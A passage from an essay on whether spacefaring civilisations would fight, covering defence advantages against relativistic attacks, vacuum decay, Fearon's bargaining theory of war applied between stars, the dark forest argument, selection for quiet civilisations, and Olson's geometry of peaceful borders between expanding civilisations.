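Attackers cannot escape the defence by going faster. Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, consider crewed ships so fast that their clocks run slow by a factor (γ) of 10,000. A 100-kilogram rock in such a ship's path would hit it with about 10²³ joules, again on the scale of the dinosaur impact. If the crew could tolerate only the acceleration of Earth's gravity, the ship could move sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres in a year, and a full turn would have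 a radius of 95 million light-years.

A defender who knew the ship's course could therefore wreck it with a few well-placed rocks. But the light from such a ship arrives only 0.15 seconds ahead of it for every year it has flown, so the defender would have to predict its course. Reiss and Feng point out that the ship could protect itself by following an unpredictable path. An uncrewed projectile could turn more sharply, but it would face the same trade-off, since greater speed shortens the defender's warning but makes dust more dangerous and steering more difficult.

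### Who the defence advantage leaves exposed

Young civilisations are the clearest exception to the defence advantage. Humanity lives on one planet, and a galactic civilisation could build telescopes that mapped its surface from Andromeda. Nobody has burned Earth, which Wiblin thinks is good evidence that no hostile galactic civilisation is nearby. He considers the risk of an attack in the next 1,000 years very low, since nobody has attacked in the past billion years.

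That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be here to notice if an attack had sterilised Earth long ago. We can also infer little from it about attackers who ignore simple life and wait for signs of technology. Light showing modern industry has travelled only a few hundred light-years, so nearly all of the Milky Way has yet to receive it.

A young civilisation could fairly quickly become harder to destroy. Wiblin expects humanity to be able to put backups on random orbits around the Sun within 1,000 years. Spreading fuel as well would take longer but would not require taking the Sun apart. Fusing the hydrogen in Jupiter, which Dyson imagined dismantling, would release as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 70 million years.

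The defence advantage might also fail to protect a civilisation from a much stronger neighbour, for example if a civilisation with 1,000 galaxies attacked one with a single galaxy. The larger civilisation would have trouble using its lead, though, because most of its galaxies would be much further from the target than its nearest one. The reasons for the defence advantage, such as light lag and the energy needed to launch projectiles, don't depend on the two sides being equal, so the physics review goes too far in calling Millidge's argument circular for assuming that they are.

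War is also more likely to be worthwhile when two groups of settlers reach a galaxy at about the same time. Settlers spreading at a tenth of light speed take about a million years to cross a galaxy like the Milky Way. If a rival arrived during that time, the two would fight over stars a few light-years apart, with months or years of warning, instead of fighting across millions of light-years.

Speculative physics might allow a weapon with no defence. The usual example is vacuum decay, the hypothetical collapse of empty space that Forethought wants its watchmen to prevent. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it coming, and the attacker would not need to aim it. It would be useless for conquest because it would destroy the attacker's territory too, but someone who wanted to destroy everything could use it. A civilisation might also trigger it by accident.

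A large population makes vacuum decay more likely. If each of 10¹¹ settled star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of triggering it, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one did so within 1,000 years. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg calls vacuum decay only a local problem, because the expansion of space would stop it from reaching everything. But if it started in the Milky Way today, it could still reach roughly 20 billion galaxies, which are all the galaxies that anything leaving now could reach.

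### What happens if defenders usually win

If holding territory is much easier than taking it, whoever settles a place first will probably keep it. Wiblin expects this to produce a stable patchwork of civilisations, with most of the universe's resources allocated during a settlement phase lasting a few million years.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) argues that if star systems are easy to defend, their initial distribution could in principle last indefinitely. If stars went to whoever claimed them first, the groups with the most power when settlement began would control nearly everything from then on. If a government auctioned the stars, the richest bidders at the time could lock in their wealth. Owners might later sell or give away some of their stars, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the initial one. Even a carefully chosen procedure could lock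 in a bad outcome if it were based on a mistaken principle.

Forethought argues that this could matter soon, because it expects advanced AI to speed up technological progress enough for large-scale settlement to become possible within the lifetime of people alive today. The first probes could carry an AI system and small robots, which on arrival would build industry and a radio telescope to receive further instructions. The sender would therefore have to decide at launch only who would own each star, and could decide later how to use it.

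The case for lasting ownership is stronger for galaxies than for single stars. Forethought's argument depends on each star system being able to hold out against its neighbours, but at ten light-years a fast projectile gives at most 13 months' warning, and dodging beams takes a lot of resources. Neighbouring owners could therefore lose stars to each other long after their galaxy had become safe from outsiders. They could avoid this by joining forces or by keeping an agreement, but the original borders would then depend on the agreement rather than on distance.

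An enemy that could never take a civilisation's galaxy might still limit how well the civilisation could use it. A civilisation that feared attack would have to abandon its swarms or treat them as expendable, and live in scattered habitats that use fuel less efficiently and take longer to communicate with each other.

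## When rival civilisations would fight and when they would settle

Being able to win a war is not reason enough to start one, because a deal can leave both sides better off than fighting would. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) gives the standard version of this argument for states on Earth.

Suppose that civilisations A and B want the same group of stars, worth 100 to each of them. If they fought, A would win everything with a probability of 0.6, and the war would cost each side 10. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than fighting. With the whole prize set to 1, the deals that both prefer to war are those in which A's share x satisfies

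p − a < x < p + b,

where p is A's chance of winning and a and b are the costs of war to A and B.

The width of this range is a + b, so the more the two sides would lose by fighting, the more room there is for a deal. A's strength shifts the range but doesn't change its width. If A's chance of winning rose to 0.9, it could demand between 80 and 100, but both sides would still gain by settling. A civilisation with more energy than its neighbour should therefore expect better terms, but the advantage doesn't give it a reason to fight.

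Fearon's result needs three assumptions: there is some true chance that each side would win, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the two can divide the prize. He points out that the lack of a higher authority doesn't explain war by itself, since it doesn't stop the two sides from finding a deal, so he looks for things that would stop them.

### Hidden strength and hidden resolve

One obstacle to a settlement is that each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't. If A thinks it has a 0.8 probability of winning and B thinks it has a 0.7 probability, A will not accept less than 70 and B will not accept less than 60. They could resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating its strength, so neither can simply believe the other. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against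 Serbia, but a German minister had already dismissed such talk as "blustering". In 1904, Japan knew that its army was better than the Russians thought, but it could not prove this without revealing its plan of attack.

Doubt about an opponent's willingness to fight can alone cause a war, even when both sides agree on who would win. Suppose A doesn't know whether war would cost B 5 or 25. B will accept a demand for 65 either way, but will accept 85 only if its costs are high. If A thinks there is more than a 43 per cent chance that B's costs are high, it does better on average by demanding 85. A might therefore knowingly accept a risk of war of up to 57 per cent.

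B cannot remove this doubt with words alone. It could take a step that a less determined side would avoid, such as mobilising its forces, but Fearon notes that such steps can make war more likely.

Light lag slows all of this, since even between civilisations ten light-years apart, a question and its answer take 20 years. But if both have reached the limits of technology, they have less to hide. Each can work out what the best possible weapons would do and estimate the other's energy use from its waste heat. Neither would know where the other keeps its reserves or how much it would sacrifice to win. Distance therefore probably adds more uncertainty about resolve than about strength.

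### Promises that cannot bind

The other obstacle Fearon finds convincing is that the two sides may both see a deal worth making but be unable to trust each other to keep it. He compares them to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believably promise not to.

The size of the problem depends on how much it helps to strike first. Let f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and s its chance if B does. A peaceful division that neither side would want to break exists only if

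f − s < a + b.

In the example, the two sides' losses from fighting add up to 20 points. If A would win 65 per cent of the time when it struck first and 55 per cent when B did, divisions that give A between 55 and 65 are stable. If the figures are 75 and 45, A needs at least 65 to be content and B will not let A have more than 55, so no division is stable.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to cause war on their own. The leaders of 1914 thought that attacking first was very valuable, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more likely that these advantages narrow the range of stable deals, which makes the other obstacles to a settlement harder to overcome. The range widens where distance favours defenders, so this danger is greatest between civilisations at neighbouring stars whose people still live on planets.

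Unequal growth creates a second problem of trust. Suppose A is weaker than B now but will soon be stronger. A would like to promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but both sides know that it will. B may then prefer to fight while it can still win, which is called preventive war. Fearon stresses that B fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, and need not fear an attack.

In his model the two sides divide a prize every year, and each counts next year's benefits at δ times the value of this year's. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ this year and p₂ in every later year. B attacks at once if

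δp₂ − p₁ > b(1 − δ)²,

where b is the cost of war to B in years' worth of the prize. Take δ = 0.95, p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.6 and b = 2. At that discount rate, owning the whole prize permanently is worth 20 years of it. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 20 − 2 = 12 to B. The best peace that A can offer is the whole prize this year, but from next year A would demand 0.7 of it, which leaves B with 6.7 in all. So B attacks.

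If fighting itself would do B little harm, then under the formula B attacks roughly when A's chance of winning grows faster than B discounts the future. If B discounts at 5 per cent a year, it would tolerate a rise in A's chance from 30 to 31 per cent in one year, but if it discounts at 0.01 per cent, it would attack over a rise from 30 to 30.01 per cent. The patience that makes distant expansion worthwhile therefore also makes preventive war more tempting.

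Between two large expanding civilisations, though, power shifts extremely slowly. If one started 100 million years before a rival that expands equally fast, and neither side had a defence advantage, its larger territory would give it about an 89 per cent chance of winning a war 200 million years after its start, and about 58 per cent after a billion years. At the 200-million-year point, the rival's chance would rise by only about 0.15 percentage points per million years. Only a civilisation that discounted the future by less than about one part in 75 million a year would go to war to prevent this shift.

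A young civilisation on one planet is a much more plausible target, because it could grow from harmless to dangerous within a few centuries. But the attacker's information would be old. In *MAD with Aliens?*, Janne Korhonen estimates that even if the Milky Way held a million civilisations, they would be about 200 light-years apart on average. An attack would therefore arrive at least 400 years after the victim gave off the signs that provoked it. If the victim's energy use grew by 2.4 per cent a year over those 400 years, it would be about 13,000 times as large. A civilisation that started at humanity's present level would then be using more energy than Earth receives from the Sun. Waste heat would by then have forced much of its industry into space, so a strike designed for one planet would miss much of the target.

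The rising side can also reduce the danger by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers did something like this when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. A civilisation could offer a neighbour some of its stars, or cap its energy use in a way the neighbour could check by telescope. Korhonen expects colonies to make their own decisions about war, though, so they might not go along with this.

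Giving up territory can create the same problem if the territory is a source of power. Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more, and the two countries went to war. Fearon finds that this leads to war only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the military balance abruptly. Civilisations trading single stars out of billions would rarely face that situation, but two powers competing for the orbits closest to the Sun might.

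### Prizes that cannot be divided

Fearon's last obstacle is a prize that cannot be divided, such as a throne. He finds it the least convincing, because rivals can usually compensate each other in some other way, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Powell (2006) goes further and argues that the underlying problem with indivisible prizes is that rivals cannot commit to keeping a settlement. In the first example, a lottery that gave A a 60 per cent chance of the whole prize would be better for both sides than war. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing, while fighting would still be worth 30 to it, so it would have a reason to break its promise to accept the result.

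Territory in space is very easy to divide because there are billions of stars and galaxies to share. Light lag and unequal growth don't change that, but they do make it harder to enforce the result of a lottery for territory, since the loser may be much stronger by the time the winner tries to claim it.

### Striking out of fear

Two sides may also fight when neither wants anything the other has. Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, quote the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who listed three causes of quarrel: competition, "diffidence" (distrust) and glory. Distrust makes people attack for safety. In a Hobbesian trap, each side attacks because it fears the other will, and its fear gives the other side good reason to be afraid too.

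A few aggressors can be enough to make every civilisation attack. Suppose that 10 per cent of civilisations always attack a neighbour they discover. The rest want peace but will strike first if the risk of being struck exceeds what they will tolerate, a limit that is spread evenly between 0 and 50 per cent. Those with a limit below 10 per cent now strike too, which raises the share of attackers to 28 per cent. That leads more of the others to strike and raises the share to 60 per cent. This is above everyone's limit, so all of them strike, including the 90 per cent who wanted peace.

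Fearon thinks states on Earth could easily avoid a trap of this kind by talking, as long as each would attack only if it expected the other to. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, argue that civilisations that know each other only by radio could not communicate well enough to do this. On an influential view in the philosophy of language, words get their meaning from how people use them in a shared setting, so someone can learn an unknown language by living among its speakers but not from signals alone. Without communication, fear pushes both sides towards the risk-dominant choice, the one that is safer for a player with no idea what the other will do. If that choice is to attack, they may destroy each other. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis conclude that spreading information about where an alien civilisation lives would be very dangerous.

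This is a serious argument about first contact between strangers, but it is much weaker for colonies of one species, which could share a language and a history. Korhonen expects a civilisation's neighbours to be of its own species more often than not. A probe that spent centuries in the other civilisation's star system could also provide the shared setting that radio lacks. Even between strangers, the trap exists only if striking is the safer choice.

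### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) contains the best-known argument that it is. One of its characters compares the universe to a dark forest full of armed hunters, each of whom shoots anyone he finds. Set out as premises, the argument is roughly this:

1. The universe holds a great many civilisations but only a fixed amount of matter.
2. Every civilisation puts its own survival first and tends to grow.
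3. No civilisation can be sure that another is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful.
4. A weak civilisation can advance so quickly that it soon becomes a threat to a strong one.
5. A strong civilisation can destroy a weaker one from a distance, at little cost and without giving itself away.

It follows that every civilisation should hide, and should destroy any other it discovers. This would explain why astronomers have not detected any.

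The idea is older than the novel. *low profile*, a 1996 mailing-list post, described it as very popular among the best writers of hard science fiction and proposed a game-theoretic simulation of civilisations that play dead.

The third and fourth premises describe the Hobbesian trap and the motive for preventive war. The fifth is the weakest, and without it the conclusion fails. Korhonen attacks it by listing what has to go right if an attacker is to escape punishment. It must identify all the important targets, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and face no third civilisation willing to act against it. The chance that at least one of these goes wrong is

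1 − P₁P₂P₃P₄.

If the attacker is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance is 18.5 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 34 per cent. The attacker would have to be more than 99.7 per cent sure of each to bring the chance below 1 per cent. For comparison, Korhonen cites a judgement that the threat of losing any ten cities would be enough to deter the United States or Russia. Even the ten largest American cities hold only about 8 per cent of the country's people.

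A failed attack could be dangerous for the attacker even if it left very few survivors. Five thousand survivors whose numbers grew by 1 per cent a year would reach seven billion in about 1,400 years. (Korhonen says little more than 700 years, which would require growth of 2 per cent.) The attacker also cannot be sure that its victim is weak, because a stronger civilisation might imitate a young one to draw out aggressors.

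Korhonen therefore predicts restraint between civilisations able to hurt each other, and indifference towards those that cannot hurt anyone. A civilisation confined to one star system is the exception, because it is easy to destroy and so has the most to fear. It might see a neighbour's ability to travel between stars as a threat in itself. A one-tonne craft at half the speed of light carries as much energy as 3.3 billion tonnes of TNT, about half the yield of all the nuclear weapons on Earth. On this account, launching an interstellar probe is riskier than sending a radio message.

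The model's estimate of the danger to the attacker is too high, because it assumes that every failed attack is punished. If only one failure in ten led to effective retaliation, the 18.5 per cent would fall to about 2 per cent. Leaving the neighbour alone is also risky, so a civilisation that cared only about survival would compare its chance of being punished for attacking with the chance that the neighbour would otherwise destroy it. Restraint is safer only if the neighbour is less likely to destroy it than an attack is to be punished, so Korhonen's result depends on civilisations being reasonably confident that most of their neighbours would not destroy them.

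*Hunters in the dark* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2013) applies game theory to the "deadly probes" scenario, a version of the dark forest in which self-replicating probes already wait near many stars and destroy any civilisation that reveals itself. Such probes would avoid two of the difficulties Korhonen raises, because their information would be recent and an attack would not reveal their makers' home. Attack then seems to carry little risk, and silence is the sensible response for everyone else. But Korhonen also objects that ancient hostile civilisations would have had time to put sentinels at most stars, and that waiting until a victim had developed technology would be a poor plan for them. The lack of any attack on Earth is decent evidence against such probes in the Solar System, but not against more distant ones that Earth's radio signals have not reached.

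Jebari and Asker (2024) argue in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that the existence of many civilisations could favour peace. If humanity found a civilisation nearby, that would suggest there are many more it has not seen. Since the neighbour has survived among them, something may be stopping civilisations from attacking each other. If both sides reason this way, neither expects an attack, so neither has reason to strike first out of fear. The argument has some force, but the neighbour may have survived because it hid well.

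*Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence* models a civilisation deciding whether to broadcast when some listeners want a conversation and others want to exploit whoever calls. In this model, the best strategy is to transmit at random, with a frequency roughly inversely proportional to the risk. That frequency can be extremely small, but there are so many stars to address that the civilisation should still send some messages.

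### Selection for staying quiet

In *Too Damned Quiet?* (Kent 2011, written in 2005), the physicist Adrian Kent suggests how the sky could be silent without any species deliberately hiding. He supposes that life is fairly common and that species from different planets have often met, with one of them usually dying out or falling silent. Species that were easy to notice would have lost most often, so the survivors would mainly be inconspicuous, whether because they were cautious, unadventurous or too strange for others to recognise as alive.

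Over time, even a small difference in risk would have a large effect on which civilisations survive. Suppose 90 per cent of civilisations are conspicuous at first, and each of these has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed every 1,000 years, while quiet ones are safe. After a million years, only about 0.04 per cent of the survivors would be conspicuous.

Kent acknowledges that predators reveal themselves to observers when they take over a conspicuous planet. They could fake the victim's self-destruction, but this would stop being believable after several cases in the same region. If the risk of exposure deterred every predator, conspicuous species would be safe again. Kent therefore expects a mixture of strategies, and claims only that evolution has greatly reduced conspicuousness, not that it always selects against it. A quiet species may also destroy a noisy neighbour simply because the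 noise could attract predators to the area, which supports his idea.

He answers three objections:

- Advanced species may have learned to cooperate. Kent hopes so, but replies that anything alive has presumably evolved to compete for scarce resources, and that human history is not encouraging.
- Openness might signal peaceful intentions. He replies that a strong aggressor may not care what a weaker species intends, and that a glance at Earth would show human intentions to be mixed.
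- Conquest might not be worth an advanced species' trouble. He replies that great empires have taken an interest in small territories because conquering them cost so little. The attack might come from "three bored undergraduate Sirians" on a holiday project.

The last reply is stronger than it sounds, because a rich civilisation would contain many groups able to attack, and an attack could come even if only one of them wanted it.

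Kent's argument is weaker for civilisations that expand, because it treats each species as holding one habitat, which a single defeat can remove. If a conspicuous civilisation's colonies each founded a new one every 1,000 years, predators would have to destroy colonies at the same rate to stop their number growing, 100 times the rate in the example above. Selection for quietness could therefore shape a population of civilisations that stay at home, but only very efficient predators could hold back one that spread. Kent admits that his outcome may not be the most likely, and asks only whether any other explanation is clearly better.

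### Wars over values

Civilisations that don't want the same stars could still fight because one objects to what the other does with its own. In *Anders Sandberg on war in space*, Sandberg's example of a very bad neighbour is a radical negative utilitarian civilisation, one that cares above all about reducing suffering. Suppose the civilisation next to it has a way of life that causes pain, but insists that this makes things better on average. The negative utilitarians would have a reason to take resources away from it, even if they had no use for them.

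This can undo Fearon's argument, which assumes that both sides lose something by fighting. A civilisation that wants its neighbour to have less benefits when war destroys the neighbour's resources. If, in the first example, this benefit exceeds A's own losses by 25, a is −25 instead of 10. A then prefers war to any deal that gives it less than 85, while B will still not give up more than 70, so no deal is acceptable to both. A defence advantage also helps less against an enemy that wants to destroy settlements rather than capture them.

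The two may still be able to reach a deal if they can bargain over how B lives as well as over who owns what. If B could prevent most of the suffering by giving up 5 per cent of what it gets from its stars, it would do better to accept that than to lose 10 per cent in a war. But A would have to believe that B was keeping its word light-years away, and B would have to believe that A would not make further demands. A also has a reason to avoid war because the war itself would cause suffering, which should matter to A more than to almost anyone.

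Baum (2010) argues in *Universalist ethics in extraterrestrial encounter* that the outcome of a meeting may depend on each civilisation's ethics as well as its strength. Energy comparisons leave ethics out. Two civilisations with plenty of room could still have reason to fight, and two that both wanted every star might agree to divide them.

### Where a peaceful border would fall

Olson (2017), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, works out what that division would look like if nobody fought. He assumes that two civilisations expand in every direction at the same speed, and that whichever reaches a galaxy first owns all of it. He expects them to share few galaxies, because self-replicating craft would fill a galaxy in less time than it takes to fly to the next.

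The border depends on how far the older civilisation has spread when the younger one sets out. If that distance is R, the border consists of all the points that are farther from the older home than from the younger one by exactly R. If both start together, R is zero and the border is a flat plane halfway between them. Otherwise it is a curved surface called a hyperboloid, which bends around the younger civilisation. On the straight line between the two homes, it lies at a distance of

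(D − R) / 2

from the younger one, where D is the distance between the homes. All distances are measured on a scale that leaves out the expansion of space.

Olson focuses mainly on a young civilisation that sets out just as it sees an older one beginning to expand. While that light crossed the distance D between them, the older civilisation covered R = vD, where v is its expansion speed as a share of light speed. The table applies his formulas to a rival 3 billion light-years away and uses Ord's count of reachable galaxies to convert volumes into galaxies.

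| Speed of both sides, share of light speed | Distance to the border, towards the rival | Galaxies the younger side gets | Share of what it would get without a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.05 billion light-years | 310 million | 55% |
| 50% | 750 million light-years | 910 million | 35% |
| 75% | 375 million light-years | 1.4 billion | 16% |
| 90% | 150 million light-years | 970 million | 6% |
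| 99% | 15 million light-years | 130 million | 0.6% |

Faster travel helps the younger side only up to about three-quarters of light speed. Beyond that, it loses more to its rival's head start than it gains from its own speed. Below about 8 per cent of light speed, the expansion of space would separate the two before they could meet. Olson finds that the distance to the rival matters little. Moving the rival from just outside our own supercluster to 8 billion light-years away changes the younger side's final volume by less than a factor of two over a wide range of speeds.

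Two visible rivals could enclose the younger civilisation, so that it met a border in every direction. If both were 3 billion light-years away and 90 degrees apart in the sky, this would happen at expansion speeds above about 76 per cent of light speed. If they were on opposite sides of the sky, 29 per cent would be enough.

A border of this kind has an advantage over a negotiated one, because nobody has to send a message to establish it. Each side keeps what it reaches first and stops where it finds the other. But the shares can be extremely unequal. In the last row of the table, the older civilisation gets about 260 times as much space as the younger. Olson assumes that neither side wants to fight, so we cannot use his geometry to predict whether the older one would respect the border. If galaxies are as easy to defend as they seem, the older civilisation would gain little by crossing the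 border, unless it objected to what was happening on the other side.
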